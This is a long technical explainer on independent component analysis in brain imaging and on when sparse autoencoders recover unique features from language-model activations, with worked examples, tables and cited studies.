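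Uniqueness follows from the theorem. Suppose an algorithm returns independent outputs, and two of them share a source. Sharing only one would make them correlated, so they must share at least two, whose contributions to the correlation cancel. By the theorem, all the shared sources are Gaussian. If at most one source is Gaussian, no two outputs can share a source, so each output is a single source.

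If two or more sources are Gaussian, their columns of A are ambiguous, but the columns for the other sources remain unique. Basic ICA ignores the order of the samples, so it would return the same components if someone shuffled the time points. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe methods that use this order to separate sources without relying on non-Gaussian distributions. These methods use differences in how each source correlates with its own past, or changes in its variance over time.

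### More sources than sensors

Superposition corresponds to a room with more speakers than microphones, which ICA researchers call the overcomplete case. Recovering the mixing matrix and recovering the sources then become separate problems.

Suppose two sensors read x₁ = s₁ + s₃ and x₂ = s₂ + s₃, so the columns of A are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Readings of (1, 1) could come from the first two sources at strength 1, the third alone at strength 1, or all three at strength 1/2. No matrix W can recover the sources, because infinitely many combinations fit the same readings. An analyst needs a further assumption to choose among them. Assuming that the fewest possible sources are active would select the third source alone, and sparse autoencoders use a similar assumption.

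The columns may still be identifiable. If each source is rarely active, most nonzero readings come from one source at a time, and a plot of the readings shows three lines along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Wang and Seigal report that even without rare activity, if no source is Gaussian, the mixing matrix is identifiable exactly when no column is a multiple of another. Two sources whose columns are multiples of each other reach every sensor in the same proportion, so the sensors pick up only their combined signal.

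A single Gaussian source is harmless when A is square and invertible, but here it can make A impossible to identify. Wang and Seigal construct two sets of independent sources, each with a Gaussian third source, that produce exactly the same readings in the example above, even though the third column of A is (1, 1) for one set and (1, 2) for the other. They also prove that with one Gaussian source and I sensors, a randomly chosen mixing matrix is almost surely identifiable for up to I(I − 1)/2 sources, which is 45 sources for ten sensors.

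### When the mixing is nonlinear

Independent component analysis depends on the sensors recording weighted sums of the sources. If x can be any smooth, invertible function of the sources, independence is no longer enough to recover them. Georges Darmois showed this in the early 1950s with a construction that produces independent outputs from almost any data.

Given a table of people's heights and weights, we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they are independent of height, and height and this percentile would pass as two independent components. But we could also start from weight and compute the percentile of height among people of the same weight, or start from some other function of the two, and get a different pair that is just as independent.

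Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, point out that the outputs are generally still mixtures of the true sources, and that the construction works even if the true sources are dependent. They also describe a second kind of counterexample, in which one stretches the scale of each source until it is Gaussian, rotates the results, and undoes the stretching. The new signals have exactly the same distribution as the old ones, but each mixes several sources.

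Extra assumptions can make the solution unique again. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs of this for sources with suitable structure over time. Gresele and colleagues instead restrict the mixing. They require small changes in different sources to move the readings in perpendicular directions, which rules out a large class of the counterexamples. Without some such assumption, independent outputs are no evidence that the method has recovered the sources.

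### How EEG and fMRI supply the data

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages with electrodes on the scalp. Tissue and bone spread the currents, so each electrode picks up activity from a large area of the brain. Jung, Bell, Sejnowski and a colleague argued that ICA suits these recordings because the currents spread without significant delay. Each reading is then close to a weighted sum of what the sources are doing at that moment. Each row of X is an electrode and each column is a time point. Each component has a time course, which is a row of S, and a scalp map, which is a column of A. This is temporal ICA, since it looks for signals whose values are independent over time.

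Hyvärinen and Oja describe a test of ICA on magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. Vigário and colleagues (1998) recorded 122 channels while a volunteer blinked, moved both eyes from side to side and bit down hard for up to 20 seconds. They also placed a digital watch a metre from the sensors. FastICA returned separate components for the blinks, the eye movements, the heartbeat and, after the researchers filtered out slow signals, the watch. Two more components matched the biting, apparently because it used two sets of muscles. The test is good evidence that ICA can isolate interference, because the experimenters had caused much of it and knew what to look for, but it is weaker evidence about sources inside the brain, for which they had no record to compare against.

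Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. In 1998, McKeown, Makeig and colleagues applied Infomax to six-minute fMRI scans in *Analysis of fMRI Data by Blind Separation Into Independent Spatial Components*. Their approach, called spatial ICA, treats each brain image as one mixture, so each row of the data matrix X is a time point and each column is a voxel. The components are maps whose values are as independent as possible across voxels. Each map has its own time course, and the time courses can be correlated with one another. The algorithm extracted 144 maps from 144 time points, though analysts can ask for fewer.

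McKeown and colleagues explain the idea with an imaginary scan of only two images, one taken during a task and one during a control period. One process is three times as strong during the task as during the control, and another is half as strong. Each voxel can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its signals in the task image and the control image. Voxels that belong only to the first process then lie along the direction (3, 1), and those that belong only to the second lie along (1, 2). ICA can find both directions, but principal component analysis, an older method that looks for the directions of greatest variance, can't, because its directions must be at right angles and these are not.

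The choice between spatial and temporal ICA is partly practical. Bordier, Dojat and Lafaye de Micheaux (2010) note that a scan has a few hundred time points but more than 100,000 voxels. Unless the analyst first compressed the data, temporal ICA would need a mixing matrix with a row and a column for every voxel, which is more than ten billion entries. They consider temporal ICA relevant when it is reasonable to assume that the sources are independent over time.

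Temporal ICA assumes that brain processes have independent time courses, an assumption that fails when a task switches on two processes together. Spatial ICA does not need this assumption, but it has trouble when processes tend to occupy the same voxels. The logistic curve in Infomax also favours sparse maps, with few highly active voxels, and researchers later disputed whether the method finds independent maps or merely sparse ones.

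### How far electrodes resemble neurons

The correspondence with a language model is closest for EEG:

| Scalp recording | Hidden layer of an MLP |
|---|---|
| Electrode reading | Neuron activation |
| Time point | Token |
| Source | Feature |
| Component | Latent of a sparse autoencoder |
| Mixing matrix | Dictionary, the set of directions that rebuild the activations |

A voxel is also analogous to a neuron, since both carry a mixture of signals. But the direct equivalent of spatial ICA would require the features' weights across neurons to be statistically independent of one another, whereas a sparse autoencoder requires only a few latents to be active on each token.

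Hyvärinen and colleagues see little difference between ICA and dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. The only real differences they see are that a probabilistic form of dictionary learning uses more components than there are observed variables and allows for noise.

Rare features should also be far from Gaussian. If a signal is zero 98% of the time and otherwise equals a or −a with equal probability, its excess kurtosis is 47 by Forré's formula, compared with −1.2 for a uniform signal. The assumption that features are independent is less safe, because many concepts occur together in text.

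The comparison between scalp recordings and a layer's activations is limited because the signals may not add up for the same reason. Physics explains why voltages from different parts of the brain add at the scalp, but it is only a hypothesis that the network has learned to represent activations as sums of features, and the evidence for it is incomplete.

Electrodes are also arbitrary in a way that neurons are not. Moving the electrodes would change the mixing matrix A but not the sources, so ICA would ideally return the same components. The same is true of replacing the readings with any invertible set of weighted sums of them. This is an advantage on the scalp, where nobody thinks the brain's activity depends on the position of an electrode. The neurons of an MLP, however, form a privileged basis. An auditor who ran ICA on their activations would get the same components from a rotated copy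 of the data, and would lose whatever information the neurons' own axes carry.

The largest difference between an electrode and a model's neuron is that the electrode only records. Removing it from the scalp doesn't change the brain's activity, but a neuron takes part in the model's computation, so ablating it can change the model's answer. An auditor can also intervene on a learned direction, whereas a scalp recording doesn't let a researcher switch off a component in the brain and observe the effect.

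## The dispute over what ICA finds in brain scans

Spatial ICA assumes that brain processes have independent maps. Researchers had no record of the brain's true sources to check the maps against, so they judged the method mainly by whether its components made sense. Between 1998 and 2013 they argued over how much it proved when the components did make sense.

### What the first maps contained

McKeown and colleagues scanned four volunteers twice each. Three did a Stroop task, in which they saw a colour word written in a different colour, such as "red" in blue letters, and silently named the colour of the letters. The fourth kept a word in mind while repeatedly adding seven to a number. In each scan, the volunteers alternated between 40 seconds of their task and 40 seconds of an easier control task.

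The usual analysis compared each voxel's signal with a reference curve, an estimate of how the signal should rise and fall in tissue that responds to the task. It counted voxels with a correlation above 0.4 as active. ICA used no such curve, but in each of the eight scans it found exactly one component that followed the alternation throughout. These components had correlations of 0.64 to 0.94 with the reference curve. They ranked between 14th and 41st in their contribution to the data, so an analyst who kept only the ten largest components would have missed them all.

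The maps of these components largely overlapped with the areas that correlation found, and also included frontal areas that correlation missed. Part of this advantage came from a steady drift in the signal of one scan. When the researchers removed the drift, correlation found frontal activity too.

Other components followed the task for only part of a scan. One was active only during the second Stroop block. Some had ring-shaped maps or sudden jumps in their time courses, which suggested head movement. Many of the smallest looked like noise, and they changed when the researchers reran the algorithm on the same data. The average voxel was active in about three components.

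To test ICA against a known answer, the researchers also added a weak artificial signal to four regions of one scan. ICA returned a separate component that covered every altered voxel and only two others. Correlation with the signal's exact time course found only 11% of the altered voxels at the usual threshold. At a threshold low enough for correlation to mark as many voxels as ICA did, about two thirds of the voxels it marked were unaltered. This is good evidence that ICA can isolate a weak signal, but the signal occupied a few small regions, and Infomax with its usual logistic curve favours maps of that kind.

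### Friston's objection

Friston (1998), in *Modes or models*, questioned whether the maps ICA produces are models of brain function. A mode is a pattern that summarises data, while a model is a hypothesis about what produced them. *Modelling with independent components* (Beckmann, 2012) summarises the argument. Different functions may have their own locations, but the brain also integrates them, so the processes behind them may share much of the same cortex. ICA might then divide these processes wrongly, because it separates them by their spatial independence.

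Two maps can overlap and still be independent. If each covers 20% of the brain, they are independent when they share 4% of it, because a voxel in the first map is then no more likely than any other voxel to be in the second. Friston's objection applies when processes share more than that.

The researchers replied that exploration and hypothesis testing complement each other. Hypothesis tests can only support or refute ideas that psychologists already have, whereas ICA can reveal activity that nobody predicted, such as the component that switched on in a single block. They conceded that ICA might break a broad activation into several maps with closely related time courses. They reported that an ICA algorithm able to find non-sparse maps had still returned only sparse ones, which suggests that the logistic curve was not the only reason the maps were sparse.

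McKeown and colleagues had already written in their original paper that when two processes overlap heavily, ICA could return three or more components, one for the shared area and one for the rest of each process. None of these three components would match either process, which is a problem for anyone who wants to count or name the brain's processes.

McKeown and Sejnowski (1998), in *Independent Component Analysis of fMRI Data*, then tested the assumptions on one of the Stroop scans by calculating how probable each voxel's time course was under the fitted model. The model fitted the areas around blood vessels worst. It also fitted the cortex, whose activity the method is meant to study, less well than white matter, which consists mostly of nerve fibres. Different mixing of sources in the cortex was probably not the cause, because a new analysis of only the poorly fitting voxels gave almost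 the same task component. McKeown and Sejnowski suggested that the cortex might contain a different number of components, or that its signals might combine nonlinearly.

They also reported signs that the task-related maps depended on one another, because removing the component that followed the whole task changed the maps of the components that followed part of it. So by the end of 1998, the method's developers had some evidence against its main assumption, although the components still made sense.

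### Eight categories in the same tissue

A harder case for independence came from Haxby and colleagues (2001), who scanned people while they looked at faces, cats, five kinds of man-made object and nonsense pictures. Each category produced a distinct pattern of response in the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain. The researchers could identify the category even after excluding the regions that responded to it most strongly. Regions that responded most to one category also carried information that distinguished the others, so labelling each region by the category it responds to most would miss much of the information in its activity. An auditor who describes a polysemantic neuron from the examples that activate it most makes a similar mistake.

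Such patterns don't settle how the cortex is organised. Cowell and Cottrell trained a neural network on six categories of photographs from an earlier fMRI study and analysed its activations as if they were brain data. The results were consistent with both Haxby's study and a 2002 study by Spiridon and Kanwisher that had seemed to contradict it.

Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, applied ICA to Haxby's scans. Each scan had eight 24-second blocks, one per category, separated by rests. Neither Infomax nor FastICA found a component for any single category. Both returned one component that was active in all eight blocks, and joining several scans did not change this.

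The researchers then regrouped the data. They cut the scans into blocks and joined blocks of the same category, which gave one series of faces, one of houses, and so on. They made separate sets from the odd and even scans, ran ICA on each series, and took the task-related map from each. To identify a category, they compared maps from one set with maps from the other:

| Analysis | Accuracy, all voxels | Accuracy, without the most responsive voxels |
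|---|---|---|
| Original analysis | 96% | 94% |
| Infomax | 89% | 80% |
| FastICA | 82% | 73% |

Each comparison in the right-hand column leaves out the voxels that responded most strongly to either category. The ICA maps therefore preserved fine detail, including differences among weakly active voxels. Keeping only the strongest voxels in a component, as analysts often do, would have removed over 60% of the remaining voxels and greatly reduced the accuracy.

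These figures show that ICA can return an informative map when independence is, as Daubechies and colleagues put it, "surely violated". They don't show that ICA can discover the categories, because the researchers used the category labels to regroup the data. To explain ICA's success without independence, the researchers looked for another property of the maps that could account for it.

### Boxes that move and change size

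The researchers simulated maps on a 100-by-100-pixel grid. Each map had a rectangular active box on a background. Pixel values were random in both but higher on average in the box. The researchers mixed two such maps in two different proportions and ran Infomax and FastICA on the mixtures.

Moving a box changes whether the maps are independent. In the main version, one box covered 15% of the grid and the other 20%. The maps are independent if the boxes share 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% of the grid, or 300 pixels. If the boxes don't overlap, the maps are dependent, because a pixel inside one box is certain to be outside the other. The researchers also varied how widely the values inside the boxes were spread:

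| Overlap | Values inside the boxes | Infomax and FastICA |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (independent) | Wide spread | Succeed |
| 3% (independent) | Narrow spread | Fail |
| None (dependent) | Wide spread | Succeed |
| None (dependent) | Narrow spread | Succeed |

With the narrow spread, both algorithms failed on independent maps and succeeded on dependent ones. A more flexible ICA algorithm, which learned each source's distribution from the data, separated the independent maps but did less well on the dependent ones, as one would expect of a method designed to find independent sources.

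The researchers next changed the size of the boxes but kept the narrow spread. With small boxes, covering 4% and 5% of the grid, both algorithms worked at every overlap tested. With medium and large boxes, Infomax worked only when the boxes had little or no overlap. FastICA did respond to independence, since it made its smallest errors when the maps were independent. But box size affected both algorithms more.

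A brain-scanning experiment supported the same conclusion. Three volunteers watched two flickering checkerboard wedges, each covering a third of a disk. In one arrangement, a third of each wedge overlapped the other, which made them statistically independent within the disk. In the others, the wedges lay apart or overlapped more. The visual cortex roughly preserves the relative areas of what a person sees, so the activity maps should have overlapped in similar proportions. Scans with one wedge at a time showed where each map should be. Independence gave ICA at best a slight advantage. Analysing a larger part of the brain helped more, and also made the active areas a smaller fraction of the voxels.

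Daubechies and colleagues concluded that Infomax and FastICA work on brain scans because they handle sparse components well, and that researchers should design methods that look for sparsity directly.

### A different explanation for the boxes

Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, argued that the simulations did not separate sparsity from the shape of the sources' distributions. Changing the size of a box changes both.

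A simplified map shows why. Suppose a map has the value 1 in a fraction p of its pixels and 0 in the rest. Its excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian signal, is

1 / (p(1 − p)) − 6

The excess kurtosis is about 15 when the box covers 5% of the map, close to 0 at 21%, and −2 at 50%. At 95% it is 15 again, because the background is now the small patch. Random variation changed these numbers in the simulations, but the medium and large boxes both had an excess kurtosis near zero. Their distributions also had two peaks, one for the background and one for the box. The version of FastICA that Daubechies and colleagues used relies on kurtosis, and the usual form of Infomax is designed for distributions with a single sharp peak and long tails, so both should do badly on such maps.

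Calhoun and colleagues tested this with sources that were independent in every case. They drew new values from the same distributions, used 100 sets of sources with a different random mixture for each, and added a very large box that covered nearly the whole map. They also tried a form of Infomax suited to flat distributions, and ICA-EBM, a flexible algorithm that can handle both flat and spiky sources. The scores below run from 0 (perfect separation) to 1, and Calhoun and colleagues count anything under 0.1 as good:

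| Box size | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Usual Infomax | Infomax for flat sources | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The standard Infomax algorithm did best with the very large box. This was the least sparse case by the measure Daubechies and colleagues had used, the fraction of pixels inside the box. ICA-EBM succeeded at every size, so the medium and large maps could be separated by their independence. The standard algorithms had failed because they assumed the wrong kind of distribution.

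The two groups also disagreed about what a source is. Daubechies and colleagues had called some of their settings optimal because the curve in Infomax matched the distribution of the values inside the box. But ICA separates whole maps, so the distribution of each source is a mixture of values from the box and the background. With the narrow spread, this full distribution had two clear peaks and the mismatch was large, though Daubechies and colleagues had called it slight.

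The same confusion affected another of their examples. They used Gaussian values to generate points that lay mostly along one of two directions, and both algorithms found the directions. Since ICA can't separate Gaussian sources, they took this as evidence that the algorithms were detecting sparsity. Calhoun and colleagues pointed out that each source switched at random between a wide Gaussian and one a tenth as wide. The resulting distribution is non-Gaussian, with a sharp peak, long tails and an excess kurtosis above 3, so ICA should succeed.

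### How much of each case holds up

Calhoun and colleagues showed that the box simulations don't establish a preference for sparsity over independence, but their explanation of the results is incomplete. With the narrow spread, the medium boxes had exactly the same distributions whether or not they overlapped, so the shape of the distributions can't explain why the standard algorithms failed on the independent maps and succeeded on the separated ones. Calhoun and colleagues replied that ICA researchers already knew the algorithms can sometimes separate dependent sources, but they used only independent sources in their own simulations.

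The result for the very large box also depends on what counts as sparse. Few of its pixels are near the background level, so it is not sparse by that standard, but only a small patch differs from the level inside the box. Calhoun and colleagues themselves noted that the measure changes with the choice of zero point. A defender of Daubechies could therefore argue that the usual Infomax still did best when most pixels were close to one value and a few were far from it.

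On that broader definition the two sides are close, because a spiky distribution is also a sparse one. Daubechies and colleagues made the connection themselves. If each voxel value c in a map has a probability proportional to exp(−α|c|), and the scan contains Gaussian noise, then the most probable maps are those that minimise

(squared reconstruction error) / (2σ²) + α × (sum of |c| over all voxels and maps)

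where σ² is the variance of the noise and α sets the strength of the penalty. The second term favours maps with little activity. An algorithm that assumes spiky independent sources can therefore end up looking for much the same maps as one designed to find sparse sources.

The checkerboard scans are harder to judge, and Calhoun and colleagues did not reanalyse them. Enlarging the region made the maps sparser but also changed their distributions, so either change could explain the improvement. By the formula for the simplified map, a wedge active in a third of the voxels has an excess kurtosis of −1.5, and the same wedge in a region ten times as large has an excess kurtosis of 25.

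The two groups also disagree about how flexible algorithms perform on real scans. Daubechies and colleagues wrote that the algorithm that learned its sources' distributions had done poorly on fMRI data, but Calhoun and colleagues objected that Daubechies's group had presented no evidence for this. Calhoun's group cited later studies in which flexible algorithms outperformed Infomax and FastICA, and attributed the popularity of these two standard algorithms largely to their inclusion in widely used software.

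Despite the criticism, the narrower point made by Daubechies and colleagues still holds, that ICA's success doesn't confirm that the sources are independent. ICA returned useful components from the overlapping category patterns and the separated boxes, even though its stated assumption of independence was false in both cases. Failure doesn't show that the sources are dependent either, since the standard algorithms failed on medium boxes that were independent.

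ICA has stayed useful while the question has remained open. Beckmann describes a finger-tapping scan in which a standard analysis found no difference between the hands. After an analyst used ICA to identify and remove artefacts, the same analysis showed clear activity in the expected motor area. Removing artefacts this way requires only that ICA separate them from the signal well enough, not that every brain process have an independent map. *A novel subject-wise dictionary learning approach* (2023) still calls spatial ICA the most successful data-driven method for brain imaging, while noting doubts about independence in fMRI.

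Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem for an auditor, except that they assume sparsity instead of independence. Their latents could have clear meanings and be useful in an audit even if the model's real features were not sparse, so clear meanings can't confirm that the features are sparse.

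## How sparse autoencoders learn features, and when those features are unique

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with one hidden layer that reconstructs each activation vector from a few active latents. An auditor who reads the latents needs to know whether a different set would have fit the activations equally well. Sparse coding theory gives conditions under which only one set fits.

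### From activation to reconstruction

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, write the usual SAE in three steps:

z = W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc

a = f(z)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector and x̂ is its reconstruction. The encoder matrix W_enc gives each latent a score, and z lists the scores. The sparsity rule f sets most of the scores to zero, and the result is the list of strengths, a. The decoder adds up the dictionary directions, which are the columns of W_dec, weighted by these strengths. Training adjusts the matrices and the constant vectors b to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², while the language model stays fixed.

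In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs of a typical small size on activations from Pythia-160M. Each activation had 768 entries, and each SAE had 4,096 latents, of which 40 were active on each token. The encoder and decoder matrices each held about 3.1 million weights, and training used 512 million tokens. Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, includes larger SAEs, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, for the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B.

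With so many latents, the sparsity rule does the real work. Without it, 1,536 of the 4,096 latents could simply copy the 768 coordinates, one latent for positive values and one for negative values of each. The reconstruction would be perfect, but it would separate nothing. Four rules are common:

| Rule | Latents that stay active | What training minimises |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | All with a positive score | Squared error + λ × sum of the strengths |
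| TopK | The k highest scores on each token | Squared error |
| BatchTopK | The highest scores in a whole batch, k per token on average | Squared error |
| JumpReLU | Scores above a threshold learned for each latent | Squared error + λ × number of active latents |

Suppose five latents have scores of 3.1, 1.5, 0.4, 0.05 and −0.2. ReLU keeps the first four. TopK with k = 2 keeps the first two, and so does JumpReLU if every threshold is 0.5. BatchTopK might keep three latents on this token and one on a simpler token in the same batch.

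The L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features, a side effect that the other rules were meant to avoid. If a single latent with a direction of length 1 has to rebuild a feature of strength s, training sets the latent's activation a to minimise (s − a)² + λa, which gives a = s − λ/2. If the feature is weaker than λ/2, the activation is zero. The designer must also fix the length of the dictionary directions, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

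A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. Its latents therefore describe the block's computation instead of the contents of one activation vector. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output, so the latents model only the part of the output that this path doesn't capture.

### Sparse coding of images

The idea comes from the study of vision. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary that could rebuild small patches of natural photographs using only a few entries at a time. The entries they found were short, localised stripes at various angles, much like the patterns that simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, note that different algorithms and different sets of photographs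 produce similar stripes. This agreement suggested that the data might determine the dictionary.

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) describes a more demanding test. Researchers took patches of 16 by 16 pixels, used a random matrix to compress each patch to half as many numbers, and learned a dictionary from the compressed data alone. The dictionary's directions looked like noise. But when the researchers correlated the strength of each entry with the original patches, the stripes reappeared. The sparse code was still recoverable after being randomly mixed into fewer dimensions, which is what superposition would require of a language model's features.

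Classical sparse coding, as Klindt and colleagues explain, alternates between searching for the best sparse code for each data point with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed. The search is slow because it starts over for every data point. An SAE replaces it with one pass through the encoder, which makes training on hundreds of millions of tokens practical but produces somewhat less accurate codes.

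### Unique codes from a known dictionary

Suppose the analyst already has the dictionary D and needs only the strengths. The spark of D is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions, meaning a set in which some direction is a weighted sum of the others. As Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) state in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, if

spark(D) > 2m

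then no activation has two different codes with at most m active entries. To see why, suppose two such codes, z and z′, gave the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ has at most 2m nonzero entries, so 2m or fewer directions would be linearly dependent, which the condition rules out.

Take the three directions from the earlier example of three sources and two sensors: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). No two are parallel, but the third is the sum of the first two, so the spark is 3. With one active entry, the condition holds, because 3 > 2, and every code is unique. With two active entries, the condition requires a spark above 4 and fails. The activation (2, 1), for instance, has three codes:

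| Strength of (1, 0) | Strength of (0, 1) | Strength of (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | −1 | 2 |

Most SAEs allow only positive strengths, which excludes the last code but not the other two. For some dictionaries, this restriction is enough to make the sparse code unique. If the three directions were 120 degrees apart, as in the toy model of superposition, every activation would have only one code with at most two positive entries and no negative ones.

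In a space of 768 dimensions, the spark can be as high as 769, and a random dictionary almost surely reaches this. Codes with up to 384 active entries would then be unique, far more than the 40 in the SAEs above. Trained dictionaries may have a much lower spark. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that many contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, one for each end of a scale. An exactly opposite pair is linearly dependent, so the spark falls to 2 and the theorem no longer guarantees that any nonzero code is unique.

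The spark is also extremely hard to compute for a large dictionary, and it ignores error. If two codes give almost the same activation, a little noise is enough to confuse them. A stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, deals with this by requiring

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z, with a small δ. Codes that differ a lot must then produce activations that differ a lot. Nelson and colleagues prove that without such a condition, two SAEs can have the same dictionary and the same reconstruction error and still activate different latents on the same input. Comparing only the dictionaries of two SAEs would miss this.

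### What the data must contain if the dictionary is unknown

An SAE has to learn the dictionary as well as the codes. The order and scale of the features remain arbitrary, as in independent component analysis, but sparsity can determine the rest even if the features are not independent.

For example, if each activation contains two active features, those with features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and those with features 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. The data must therefore contain enough activations to determine each plane, and enough different combinations of features for the planes to cross.

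Hillar and Sommer turned this into a theorem. Suppose K features have directions that satisfy the spark condition, exactly m are active at a time, and the data include at least m + 1 random examples of every possible combination. Then, with probability one, any dictionary of K directions that rebuilds all the examples exactly, with at most m active entries each, is the original one up to order and scale. The theorem applies to any learning algorithm that achieves this. The number of combinations grows very quickly:

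| Features | Active at once | Possible combinations | Samples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 84 | 336 |
| 100 | 5 | 75 million | 452 million |
| 4,096 | 40 | About 3 × 10⁹⁶ | About 10⁹⁸ |

No language model will ever process that many tokens, and most combinations of features never occur in text. Garfinkle and Hillar showed that far fewer combinations can suffice. Each feature must be the only one that belongs to all of the chosen combinations containing it. For example, place nine features in a 3 by 3 grid and use the three rows and three columns as the combinations. Each feature is the only one in both its row and its column, so these six combinations can replace all 84. Each combination then needs more examples, 169 by their formula, or 1,014 in total. Their result also requires only a weaker version of the spark condition, which applies to the combinations in the data.

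The theorem allows for noise and for a wrong guess about the number of features. The error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to the reconstruction error, as long as that error is small enough. If the analyst learns ten directions from the grid data instead of nine, at least eight of the true ones will be among them. The guarantee weakens with every extra direction and disappears at 18 learned directions. In general, when more than one feature is active at a time, the guarantee never covers a dictionary twice the true size.

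### How real SAEs measure up

These theorems give sufficient conditions, so an SAE that doesn't meet them could still find the right features. Sample size is probably the least serious problem. Nelson and colleagues trained one of their modified SAEs on artificial data with 4,096 planted directions, 40 of them active at a time. Separate training runs produced almost identical dictionaries, even though the SAE was trained on about 82 million samples, far fewer than 10⁹⁸.

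Reconstruction error is a more serious obstacle. According to Wang and colleagues, Song and colleagues showed in 2025 that a TopK SAE's dictionary satisfies the spark condition if the SAE reconstructs its data perfectly. But the standard TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a squared error of 0.17 on activations scaled to length 1. It is also unknown how many features a language model has, so an analyst can't tell whether a dictionary has twice as many features as the model or a tenth as many.

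The encoder adds errors of its own. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features 120 degrees apart in the plane and true strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The paper's optimal SAE, which has no bias or L1 penalty, returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this loss is unavoidable. Equal amounts of the three features cancel, as in the toy model, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 give exactly the same activation. But a proper search would at least have returned 0.4 and 0.2. The SAE misses the second feature because its encoder measures the activation along each direction separately and doesn't correct for their overlap.

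In another of their examples, the strongest feature comes out weaker than one with half its true strength. An auditor who ranks latents by strength would look at the wrong one first. Cui and colleagues prove that these errors vanish when features are so rare that two are almost never active at once. The SAEs described above keep about 40 latents active on each token, which suggests that language models are far from this limit.

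With a ReLU encoder, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single latent can exactly separate a concept's examples from the rest only if the smallest convex region containing those examples does not overlap the smallest convex region containing all the others. A single latent therefore cannot exactly separate a concept whose examples are surrounded by other examples, however long the SAE trains.

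### SAEs designed to be identifiable

Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK design in three steps. They first let strengths be negative, so that one latent could replace a pair of opposite latents. They then added a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards the restricted isometry property, but only for latents likely to compete on the same input. Finally, they replaced the single encoder pass with five rounds, each of which can correct for the latents chosen in the previous one.

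The table compares pairs of SAEs trained from different random starts, with their latents matched. "Directions" is the average cosine similarity between matched dictionary directions. "Active latents" is the number of matched latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. Identical SAEs would score 1 on both measures.

| SAE | Artificial data: directions | Artificial data: active latents | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: active latents |
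|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative strengths | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With five encoder rounds as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On the artificial data, the complete design solves the problem. However, some of the first improvement comes from how the test was built, because the planted features had both positive and negative strengths, and the standard TopK SAE can't represent both with one latent. On Pythia, allowing negative strengths without the other changes gave the most consistent results. The five-round encoder had the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs but was slightly less consistent than the standard SAE.

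Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training the larger encoder. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations aren't sparse sums from a single fixed dictionary, in which case better training wouldn't help. The more consistent designs also weren't clearly more useful. All four designs scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on a test of how well their latents identified known concepts.

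Wang and colleagues tried to give the latents a fixed order. They built on Matryoshka SAEs, which train the first part of the dictionary, and successively larger parts containing it, to reconstruct activations without the remaining latents. Their version treats every latent as a possible cut-off point. They tested it on 100 planted directions in 80 dimensions with five active at a time. This setting almost surely satisfies the spark condition, which makes the true dictionary the only exact solution. A standard SAE still did not find it, and its directions had an average similarity of 0.48 to the true ones, compared with 0.81 for the ordered version.

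On Gemma-2-2B, the ordered SAEs agreed better than the Matryoshka SAEs on the order of their latents and on roughly the first thousand directions, but they agreed less across all 4,096 directions.

### Absorption

Garfinkle and Hillar's condition fails when one feature never occurs without another, and more data can't fix this. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "snake" as two separate directions. Every combination that contains "snake" also contains "starts with S", so no set of combinations has only "snake" in common.

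The sparsity rule then favours the wrong pair of latents. Let the two directions be at right angles, each with length 1 and strength 1, so that the activation on "snake" is their sum:

| | Separate latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
| First latent's direction | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| Second latent's direction | "snake" | "starts with S" and "snake" combined |
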